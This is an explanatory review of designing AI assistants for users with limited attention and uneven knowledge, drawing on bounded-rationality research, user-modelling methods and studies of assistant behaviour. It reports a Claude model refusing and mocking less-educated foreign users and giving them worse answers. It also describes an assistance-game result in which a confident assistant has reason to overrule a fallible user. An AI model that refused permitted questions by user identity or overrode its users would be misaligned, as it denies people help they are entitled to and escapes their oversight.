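# Designing conversational AI assistants for users with limited attention and uneven knowledge

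## What it means for a user to be bounded

A conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers people in ordinary language over a series of turns. Each is built on a large language model, which reads the conversation so far and writes a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict text from a huge body of writing. They then have people rate or compare its replies, and train it to produce more of the kind people rate highly. People usually rate helpful replies highly, but the ratings measure approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

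How much a reply helps also depends on its reader. People skim, know some things well and others hardly at all, and use shortcuts to reach conclusions. Economists and psychologists call this bounded rationality. People reason with limited time, attention, memory and information, so they settle for workable choices instead of computing the best one. Their shortcuts, called heuristics, are mental rules that take little effort and usually work, but fail in predictable ways. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, argues that most assistants are still designed as if users weigh evidence carefully and spot implausible claims, and proposes designing them to work with people's heuristics.

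### Simon and the good-enough choice

The idea of bounded rationality comes from Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon traced it to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The heads of two city agencies that jointly ran the playgrounds seemed to agree on the aims but fought over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The textbook rule in economics was to shift money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good, but the officials could not follow it because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either achieved.

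In the classical model of choice, a person must know every option, work out what follows from each, be certain how much each result is worth, and compare all the results on a single scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, when a choice has any complexity. In a later lecture, he called rationality bounded when it falls short of omniscience, and he named the main shortfalls: people do not know all the alternatives, are unsure about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences.

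On Simon's account, people instead form an aspiration level, a standard that an option must reach to be good enough, and search until they find an option that reaches it. They take the first one that does. Simon called this satisficing. His example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, and so treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory. Simon defended this by pointing out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The standard also rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

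Selective search can save an enormous amount of effort. In the middle of a chess game, there are roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two such positions, because he looked only for clearly won outcomes and moves that might lead to them.

A person who satisfices takes the first option that seems good enough, without estimating whether further search would be worthwhile. An economist might still describe this as ordinary optimisation, in which people search until the effort of looking further outweighs the likely benefit. Simon showed in 1956 that the problem can be written that way, and the economist George Stigler built an influential theory on the same basis in 1961. But a person following that rule would have to estimate the effort and benefit of further search in a situation already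 too complicated to calculate. Someone who reads an assistant's reply only until a suggestion sounds good enough is satisficing, so the order of the suggestions matters a good deal.

### Two readings of heuristics

Psychologists later took the study of heuristics in two directions. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described heuristics as useful rules that also produce systematic errors, and compared them to judging distance by sharpness. Nearer objects usually look sharper, so the rule has some validity, but in poor visibility it makes people overestimate distances.

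One experiment tested how people use base rates, meaning how common something is before any specific evidence is considered. Subjects read short personality sketches of people drawn from a group of 100 professionals and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. Some subjects believed that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. By the laws of probability, the odds on "engineer" should have been higher in the engineer-heavy group by a factor of (0.7/0.3)<sup>2</sup>, or about 5.4, for every sketch. The two sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they read a sketch with no relevant information, they put the chance at one half. Experienced researchers made similar mistakes when they judged by intuition, so training is only a partial protection.

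The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the main proponent of the opposing reading. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that heuristics got a bad name because nearly every experiment in the biases tradition was designed to show people breaking a rule of logic or probability. They describe a heuristic called take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger checks the available clues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and chooses on that clue alone. The deciding clue might be that only one of the cities has a team in the top football league. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted more accurately than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting many clues at once, and used an average of 2.4 clues to regression's 7.7.

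Regression fitted the existing data better than the shortcut did, but it predicted new cases less well because it had also fitted random quirks in the old ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a stronger claim than the familiar one that shortcuts save a lot of effort with a small loss of accuracy. They hold that in some environments extra information makes judgment worse even when it takes no effort to get, chiefly where the outcome is hard to predict and there are few past cases.

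The two camps agree more than their dispute suggests. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", and Gigerenzer and Brighton ask in which environments a given heuristic fails. How well a heuristic works depends on the environment, and an assistant changes the environment. Among people, a smooth, confident explanation is often some evidence that the speaker knows the subject, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. A habit of trusting such explanations that worked well enough with doctors and teachers may therefore work badly with an assistant, even though the person hasn't changed.

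### Resource rationality

A more recent approach tries to keep the mathematics of rational choice while accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define a resource-rational mind as the one that does best with the mental resources it has. They judge a heuristic by weighing the quality of the decision it leads to against the time and effort it uses, which the person could have spent on something else. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If the second one they examine pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, it is sensible to stop there, since examining the other five may not be worth the effort. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people need not work this out on the spot, because evolution and learning have already largely shaped which heuristics they use.

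On this view, a user who skips the last four paragraphs of a reply may be using their attention well. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know whether people really are so well adapted, and they offer the approach as a method for building models of thought, not as a new standard for judging people. AI safety researchers have still adopted it because, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, the humans whom an AI system should serve have limited cognitive abilities.

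Fu and Sridharan (2026) side with Gigerenzer in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, and think that both the biases tradition and the optimisers have strayed from Simon. They argue that optimising requires a known set of possible situations and outcomes, which nobody has in much of life. Lieder and Griffiths partly address this by also defining a version of their theory that requires only the best heuristic given what experience has taught about the environment. The disagreement remains because that version still needs probabilities over what the environment might be like. The dispute matters less than it might for the design of an assistant, since all sides expect users to stop early and leave information unused.

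### Three limits and one headache

A user can be "bounded" in several ways, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, a person at home might ask an assistant about a sudden, severe headache. The cause is probably not dangerous, but it could be a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the fluid-filled space around the brain. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, estimates that this affects between 2 and 20 people in 100,000 each year. The key warning sign is a headache that typically reaches its worst within one to five minutes, and NICE recommends sending anyone with a suspected bleed to an emergency department immediately.

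The person may fail because their attention runs out. The assistant's reply contains the right advice, but in its fifth paragraph, after dehydration, eye strain and tension. The person reads two paragraphs, drinks a glass of water and lies down. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes Simon's 1971 line that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention", and a longer, more thorough reply would only make this problem worse. The assistant should put the action first and cut most of the rest. NHS 111 Wales' public page *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* gives the action in a few words: dial 999 and ask for an ambulance.

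The person may also lack knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that speed of onset matters will write "terrible headache, what can I take?" and leave out that the pain peaked within a minute. The assistant can't learn this by reading the message carefully, so it has to ask how quickly the pain reached its worst and say that a sudden onset means emergency care. Such omissions are common. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), volunteers acted out medical scenarios with one of three language models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

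The third possibility is a failure of reasoning. This person has read the warning, knows that the pain peaked in a minute, and has looked up how rare such bleeds are. They conclude that because at most one person in 5,000 has one in a given year, they can wait until morning. The figure is right, but the rate for the whole population is a poor guide to the risk for someone who has just had a thunderclap headache. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, who ignored the base rate, this person relies on the wrong one. NICE acknowledges that most people with a thunderclap headache do not have a bleed, but going to hospital is still justified because a missed haemorrhage is far worse than a wasted evening. Repeating the warning or asking another question about symptoms would achieve little. The assistant should accept the figure, point out the faulty step, and still send the person to hospital.

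An assistant sees only the messages, and all three people might end the conversation with "thanks, I'll get some rest". Bad outcomes can also start with the assistant. Two volunteers in the study by Bean and colleagues described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

### Five common biases

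Five biases come up repeatedly in work on assistants. Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or answer to pull later estimates toward it, even when it carries no information. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe whatever fits an opinion one already holds. Framing effects occur when people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are worded or arranged, such as a 90 per cent chance of survival and a 10 per cent chance of death. The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. Judging by fluency means treating a statement as more likely to be true because it is easy to read.

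Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. Subjects watched it stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A conversation could plausibly produce the same thing. Liu suggests that one confident reply can act as an anchor, that repeated agreement can harden a mistaken belief, and that order and layout alone can act as a frame, but the article is a research programme and reports no experiments. Bean and colleagues describe some suggestive cases. Several of their users asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model could usefully say. One user explained a decision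 by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Not all five are strictly errors of reasoning. People often keep a default through inattention, because they never looked at the alternatives.

### Expert here, novice there

Knowledge varies between people and, within one person, between subjects. Gobet (2016), in *From Bounded Rationality to Expertise*, lists limited attention and slow learning among the restrictions on human thought, and together these two explain much of the unevenness. Expertise takes years to build, and a tax lawyer cannot spend the same years learning neurology.

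Expertise includes a sense of what is relevant, but that sense is less reliable outside the expert's field. Simon and his colleague DeWitt Dearborn studied how business executives saw the main problem facing a company in a casebook. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation, though all were competent and looking at the same case. People rarely discover such blind spots in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people do not naturally keep a tally of how often their confident predictions come true, so a person can be wrong half the time when "90 per cent sure" and never find out.

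A tax lawyer may ask a precise question about capital gains, using every term correctly, and twenty minutes later ask about a headache without mentioning how fast it came on. The tax question is good evidence of the lawyer's knowledge of tax, but it gives almost no indication of what they know about headaches.

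## How an assistant can model the person it talks to

### From stereotypes to assistance games

A user model is an assistant's representation of a person's goals, knowledge, beliefs and limits. Some assistants keep an explicit one, such as a profile or a list of remembered facts. Others have only an implicit one, which the language model forms internally from the conversation and which is hard to inspect.

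Programs have modelled their users since at least 1979, when the American computer scientist Elaine Rich described Grundy, which recommended novels. Users described themselves in a few words, and Grundy guessed their other traits using stereotypes, which are sets of traits that tend to go together. It revised its guesses when someone turned down a book. Later programs estimated users' skill from their behaviour. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1987 help program for the Unix operating system that added examples for beginners, and a 2004 spoken email system that tracked time-outs, interruptions and requests for help.

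A stereotype lets an assistant easily fill gaps in what it knows about a user, but the assistant also needs a way to act sensibly when its guess may be wrong. Researchers study this with assistance games, formal models in which a human and an assistant share a reward but only the human knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out the three principles behind these games. The assistant's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

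In a simple version, the assistant can act, do nothing, or let the human decide. Suppose it has drafted an email and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the email will do 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance that it will do 10 units of harm. Sending it immediately is worth 2 units on average. Letting the user decide is worth 6 if the user always decides correctly, and 4 if the user decides correctly 80 per cent of the time. In both cases, the assistant should leave the decision to the user. But if the assistant is certain that the email will do good, sending it is worth 10 and leaving the decision to the fallible user is worth only 8. A confident assistant with an error-prone user therefore has a reason to overrule the user, even when its confidence is mistaken.

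Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant with a fully rational user always stays under the user's supervision, but an assistant with a boundedly rational user can do so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the user wants. In practice, asking users what they want also takes up their time, so the answer has to be worth the interruption.

### Working back from a choice to a goal

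An assistant can infer what someone wants from what they do by using Bayes' rule:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

Here g is a possible goal, and a is an action, such as a message or a choice between suggestions. P(g) is the probability of the goal before the action, P(a | g) is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way, and P(g | a) is the probability of the goal after the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant calculates the right-hand side for every goal, then scales the results to add up to one. P(a | g) is the difficult part because it requires a theory of how people pursue their goals. If the theory assumes that people never make mistakes, a single mistake by the user can permanently rule out their true goal.

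The usual theory is the noisy-choice rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule, which Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, credit to a 1959 book by Duncan Luce:

P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

U(a) is how much option a is worth to the person, and exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The parameter β (beta) measures how closely the person's choices follow these values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. In between, they make small mistakes more often than large ones.

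Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want to save time or save money. It offers a fast train and a cheap one, and either kind of user values the train that suits them 2 units more than the other. The user books the fast train. With β = 1, the booking raises the probability that the user wanted to save time from 50 to 88 per cent. With β = 0.25, which means the user's choices are much noisier, the probability rises only to 62 per cent.

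The noisy-choice rule has no place for defaults. A bounded version adds one:

P(a) ∝ q(a) exp(κ U(a))

Here q(a) is the probability that the person would pick a with almost no thought, perhaps because it comes first or is already selected. The parameter κ (kappa) is how far thinking about value moves them away from q. At κ = 0 they follow q. This formula is the exact solution for someone who maximizes the average value of the outcome minus a penalty for departing from q. The penalty is 1/κ for each unit of relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If q is the same for every option, the formula reduces to the noisy-choice rule.

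Now suppose the assistant had listed the fast train first, and that 90 per cent of people would take the first option without thinking. With κ = 1, the same booking raises the probability that the user wanted to save time to only 64 per cent, instead of the earlier 88 per cent. An assistant that ignores the effect of its own layout will mistake it for the user's preference, and may list fast trains first next time for that reason.

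### Planning, memory and false beliefs

Both formulas leave out how hard an option is to find. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star whenever the route to the orange one is difficult to work out. The noisy-choice rule depends only on how much the person values each star, so it can't explain the switch. Jacob and colleagues propose estimating how much computation a person does before acting, which they call an inference budget. In the maze, the budget is how many steps ahead the person looks.

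In simulated mazes, their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of moves, against 20 per cent for the noisy-choice rule. The gain nearly disappeared with real people. In chess it predicted 44.2 per cent of human moves, against 43.8 per cent for the best existing alternative, and in a game of describing colours the two methods were about equal. The estimated budgets still made sense, as they were larger for stronger chess players and for players with more time per move. Estimating budgets could help an assistant choose between giving someone a hint and giving them more time, even if it barely improves prediction.

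People can also fail completely at what they were trying to do. Infants of 18 months can recognise this and will offer help to an adult whose plan has failed. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program with a similar ability. They modelled a person who plans only part of the way to a goal, carries out that part, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. In one maze, a person heading for a blue gem uses up a key on the first door without realising that they will need two more keys. The person never gets the gem, but the program correctly infers that they wanted it.

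The researchers compared the program's guesses with those of eight people who watched the same ten walks through the mazes. The program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human guess, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.51 for a method based on the noisy-choice rule. When a walker turned back to fetch a second key, that method kept favouring the old goal because it treats turning back as random noise. Eight people is a small group, and the program chose from a fixed list of at most 20 goals, while a person talking to an assistant could want almost anything.

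A user may also plan well from a false belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on imperfect memories. The simulated user starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze, can step down to look at an object such as a ball, and must then walk to the arm that holds the same object. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. The user works out where the goal probably is from the remaining memories and acts on that belief.

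Changing θ alone changes the user's behaviour. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the user looks once and walks straight to the goal. At 0.4, the user looks several times before leaving. At 0.7, the user sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. At 1, the user guesses without looking.

An assistant can't see θ or the user's memories, so it has to estimate both from the user's moves. Zhu and colleagues do this with nested particle filtering. The program keeps a set of guesses about θ, called particles, and for each of them a second set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every move, it lets each guessed memory decay at the guessed rate, works out what the user would then believe, and calculates how likely someone with that belief would be to make the move the user made. It then gives more weight to the guesses that made the move likely and less to the rest.

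The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps, and after 100 steps it was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the estimate moved back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because similar memory limits lead to similar walks.

The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. It gave moderately forgetful users many more hints of both kinds, often just before the final turn. When θ was 0.9 or higher, it relied on direct instructions, since those users would forget a reminder immediately. All of the users were simulated, and their forgetting exactly matched the model of forgetting built into the program. The program also had the layout of the maze and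 the aim of the task, which is far more information than an assistant usually has about a conversation.

### When a user asks the same question twice

In Zhu and colleagues' maze, going back to check is a sign of forgetting because users have no other reason to do it. In a conversation, users may repeat a question for several reasons. For example, a tenant pastes in a lease and asks whether they can leave early. The assistant replies that they can leave at any time after month six if they give two months' notice. Forty minutes later, the tenant asks again. They may have forgotten the answer or never read it, which would look much the same to the assistant. They may also have read it without understanding it, or understood it but not believed it.

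A tenant who repeats a question may have forgotten the answer, misunderstood it or doubted it. The wording, the timing and anything the tenant adds are better clues to the reason than the repetition alone. A tenant who has forgotten will probably use nearly the same words as before, after a gap or a change of subject, and not mention the first answer. One who didn't understand is more likely to come back quickly with a narrower or slightly confused question, such as "so does the notice end in month six?" They may also reveal a plan that doesn't fit the answer, like moving out the week after giving notice. A tenant who doubts the answer tends to mention something that conflicts with it ("my landlord says it's a year") or ask where the lease says so. Some doubtful tenants will repeat the question word for word to see whether the answer changes, and at first the assistant can't distinguish them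 from tenants who forgot.

Bayes' rule can combine these clues. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and the tenant repeats the question word for word. The probability of this is 0.6 if they forgot the answer, 0.1 if they didn't understand it and 0.2 if they didn't believe it. The probability that they forgot is now 67 per cent. Then the tenant mentions the landlord, which has a probability of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 under the three explanations. The probability of disbelief rises to 82 per cent, and that of forgetting falls to 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how one remark can outweigh a pattern that seemed clear.

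A tenant who asks the same question twice may have forgotten the answer, been confused by it or doubted it. When the assistant can't yet tell which, a good reply helps in all three cases and prompts a response that helps tell them apart. The assistant could write, "Yes, after month six with two months' notice (clause 14), so if you gave notice on 1 July you could leave on 1 September." The short restatement is enough for someone who forgot, the dates help someone who was confused, and the clause number gives a doubter something to check. A response like "Thanks, I'd lost track" then suggests the tenant had forgotten, and "but clause 3 says twelve months" suggests disbelief. The worst reply would treat the repeated question as an objection and soften a correct answer, because a tenant who had only forgotten would get a worse answer than the first one.

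An assistant whose user model accounts only for memory loss would attribute all of this to forgetting. It would keep sending reminders to a tenant who remembered the answer but thought it was wrong.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

The tenant's case might seem to need only more observation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation is not enough, however much of it there is. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The behaviour, π, is the result of applying one to the other:

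p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

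Some of the explanations that fit a person's behavior are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person always wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. A third gets the person's goals backwards and assumes they plan so badly that they always get the opposite of what they aim for. If someone skims a warning and goes to bed with a dangerous headache, the first explanation implies that they don't care about their health, the second that they wanted to skip the warning, and the third that they hope to get worse and fail whenever they recover.

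Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner that follows Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation, would settle on an absurd one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and the reversed one is about as short as the true one because it only adds two minus signs. A realistic account needs a lot of extra detail, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture that they argue for but don't formally prove.

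Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. An assistant could have some of these assumptions built in and learn the rest from data. One approach starts by assuming that people are roughly rational with some noise, then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit their systematic errors.

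The models of planning and memory can separate goals from errors because their designers specified either the goal or the planning style in advance. Zhu and colleagues give their program the goal and the way memory fails, so it estimates only the rate of forgetting. Tan and colleagues fix the style of planning and estimate the goal.

Resource rationality might supply more principled assumptions about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this can be done in practice. They also object that it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

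Users can tell the assistant what they want or why they did something. A tenant who writes "sorry, I forgot" has explained enough for most purposes. But a message is also behaviour, and it is evidence only if the assistant assumes that people are mostly sincere and know themselves reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as small as the order of the questions. Benavoli and colleagues add that someone forced to choose between two options they can't rank may choose differently on different days, and an assistant will mistake this for error when the person has no settled preference.

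The theorem is sound, but its most extreme cases are easy to exclude, because almost any designer would assume that users are not trying to make themselves worse off. Assumptions about ordinary behaviour need more care. A user who stops reading after two paragraphs may be careless or may be using their time well, and an assistant has to make some assumption about this before it can learn anything from where people stop.

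### Estimating what someone knows

Knowledge seems easier to infer than goals, since people show it in how they write. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tested a system that estimates a user's expertise for each question from its text and how the person typed it. The 40 participants had backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business, and each did a task in all three subjects. For each of 1,270 questions, participants rated their own expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The system recorded how long they held each key, the gaps between keys, their speed and their use of backspace. It then gave a language model a summary of this typing data for each word, along with ten earlier questions from the same person and their expertise ratings.

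The estimates were off by 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.49 with the text alone and 0.79 with the typing alone. Park and colleagues emphasise the larger gap between their system and the best earlier method, which had an error of 1.16. That comparison is weak because just over half of the questions came from self-rated novices, so always answering "novice" would give an average error of about 0.95 on the full set. Most of the system's accuracy came from the text and the ten rated examples, and typing improved it modestly.

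Typing patterns helped the system estimate expertise when the wording was misleading. One self-described expert wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". From the text alone, the system classified this person as a novice asking for an overview, but they had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. Slow typing can also come from tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment, so an assistant using this signal could underestimate a disabled expert. Using it also requires recording how people type, which can help to identify them.

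Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the system adapted its answers to people's own ratings of their expertise. In a follow-up with 16 of the participants, satisfaction was 3.59 without adaptation, 3.98 with estimated expertise and 4.01 with self-rated expertise. The last two did not differ significantly, so the estimates were good enough for adapting answers. However, people may be satisfied with a simple answer that leaves out something important.

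Li and colleagues also measured performance, in a study of passive personalisation, where the assistant adapts its answers without giving the user control over how. Users of a business data platform had ten minutes for each of two sets of eight exam questions. They used an ordinary assistant for one set and an assistant adapted to their level for the other. The adapted assistant gave novices more explanation and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short, technical answers. The researchers worked out each person's level beforehand from their job and experience, so the study did not test whether an assistant can detect expertise.

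On questions where people used the assistant, the average score rose from 58.1 to 62.0 per cent. Novices improved from 49.2 to 56.0 and experts from 68.3 to 74.2, but intermediate users fell from 56.3 to 51.3. With only 13 people in the analysis, these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also reported slightly more mental effort and frustration with the adapted assistant, probably because its answers to novices were longer and slower to arrive. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they preferred the adapted ones about 80 per cent of the time. The same person may want a thorough explanation in the evening and a single line during an exam, so expertise alone can't determine how long an answer should be.

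The study's most useful finding is that long, technical questions don't reliably indicate expertise. In an earlier set of 1,198 questions, experts wrote longer questions than intermediate users and used more technical terms. In the exam, however, novices' questions averaged about 20 words to the experts' 11 and contained more jargon, and a language model rated them as showing more expertise. The novices had copied the exam's wording, often word for word, because they didn't know how to break the problem down. An assistant that judged expertise by question length and jargon would have given the novices its shortest and most technical answers.

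The same thing can happen whenever people borrow expert language, such as when they paste in a solicitor's letter or a lab report. An assistant should give more weight to how a person uses a term than to its presence, and should be ready to revise its estimate of what they know after the next message.

### Worse answers for some users

A language model can also change its answers according to who the user seems to be, even if nobody designed it to. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now long out of date, on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. There were 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin.

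All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone less educated or less fluent. Accuracy fell most when a biography combined these disadvantages. In one comparison, Claude answered 95.6 per cent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8 per cent for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7 per cent for a less educated American and 69.3 per cent for a less educated Iranian. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent with no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending or mocking. It declined to tell a less educated villager when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

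The pattern varied by model. GPT-4 showed no significant gap when the biographies differed mainly in education. Llama's score on the science questions fell from 88.7 per cent without a biography to 67.4 per cent with one describing a highly educated American, so part of its drop came from including any biography at all. Many of the biographies were also caricatures, such as a man called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and few people describe themselves that way when asking a science question.

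In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with identity implied by dialect. They asked two small open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. When a prompt stated that the user was Black, the models refused more often. When it instead used African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers came slightly closer to the reference text, but their tone was more negative. The dialect appeared only in a short instruction the researchers wrote, so the results may not hold for people who speak these dialects. Still, a test that only states identities could miss how models respond to most users, who never state theirs.

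Fluency seems to have a smaller but more consistent effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help and produced English versions at different levels of skill, mostly by using a language model to translate Chinese originals. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. The models' answers reproduced the requests' weak organisation and limited vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of a request's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top on one aspect would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

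Some of that gap may arise because a less developed request can give a model less information. The effect on users is the same whatever the cause, and these users may have turned to an assistant precisely because they find writing in English difficult. Neither of the 2026 studies tested the leading commercial assistants, so the size of the gap in those is unclear.

### How a wrong user model does harm

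A wrong user model can harm the user. An assistant that underestimates someone may oversimplify, leave out an option or refuse to answer. If it overestimates them, it may skip the basic point they most need. A tax lawyer with a headache, for example, might get a brisk, technical reply that assumes they know why it matters how quickly the headache began.

Mistakes about what a user knows can also sustain themselves. If an assistant gives someone only simple explanations, that person can only ask simple follow-up questions, which seem to confirm that they are a beginner. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that memory features could carry such a judgment from one conversation to the next. The user may never notice, since people rarely see the answer someone else would have received, and those who know least about a subject are the least able to spot what is missing.

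An assistant can also model users who don't reveal anything on purpose. *DAIQ* (2025) examines how language models infer demographic traits from questions, and warns that systems may store these inferences as hidden profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of.

The safest use of a user model is to adjust the order, wording and amount of explanation while keeping the facts and essential advice the same. Developers can test for this by changing only the apparent user and comparing the answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 102 medical questions to check whether a model was more likely to recommend seeking medical help for some groups than for others. Some differences are legitimate because age and sex can change a person's medical risk, but schooling and fluency don't affect whether a sudden, severe headache needs an ambulance.

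## What happens when people ask about things they do not understand well

### Describing a gap from the inside

An assistant learns what a person needs mainly from what they type, and people find it hardest to describe what they need when they don't understand the subject. Researchers working on libraries and search systems recognised this problem long before chatbots. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, called it an anomalous state of knowledge, in which a person realises that they don't know enough to deal with a problem but usually can't specify what information would help.

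When Belkin and colleagues were writing, search systems looked for the document that most closely matched the user's request. They objected that a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from someone who lacks that knowledge, so there is little reason to expect the two to look alike. Someone who searches for "terrible headache, what can I take?" will find pages about painkillers, because those match the words. The warning about headaches that peak within a minute is on a page they don't know to look for. Belkin and colleagues judged that matching would suit only two of the 35 people in their own study. They proposed asking people to describe their problem and having the system work out what was missing.

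In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the American librarian Robert Taylor had already described how such a need turns into a question. He distinguished four levels. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction. The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's head. The formalised need is a clear statement of what they want to know. The compromised need is the question they actually ask, reworded to fit what they think the library can deliver. For example, a worker might feel uneasy about a new contract, worry about hours and pay, and settle on wanting to know whether the employer can change their shifts without their consent. They then type "zero hours contract template" because it sounds like something a computer can find.

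A good reference librarian starts from the compromised question and works back to what the person needs. Taylor interviewed librarians and found that they tried to learn the subject, why the person wanted the information, the person's background, how the question fitted the way the library organised its files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought the person's reason was probably the most important of these, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. One person who asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* wanted it for a company proposal on commercial aviation. Another asked whether a certain place existed, but needed information on rat repellents.

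Taylor's evidence comes from interviews with specialist librarians, whose users were unusually motivated, and includes no measurements of how often the questioning helped. Some people who ask for *Aviation Week* just want the magazine. But the risk Taylor identified is greater with a language model than with a card catalogue. A badly chosen catalogue heading often turns up nothing useful, which prompts the person to try again. One of Taylor's students, for example, ran out of sources on a particular amplifier and had to broaden the question. A language model can write a fluent answer to almost any compromised question, so the person may get no sign that they asked the wrong one.

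### A trial with 1,298 people

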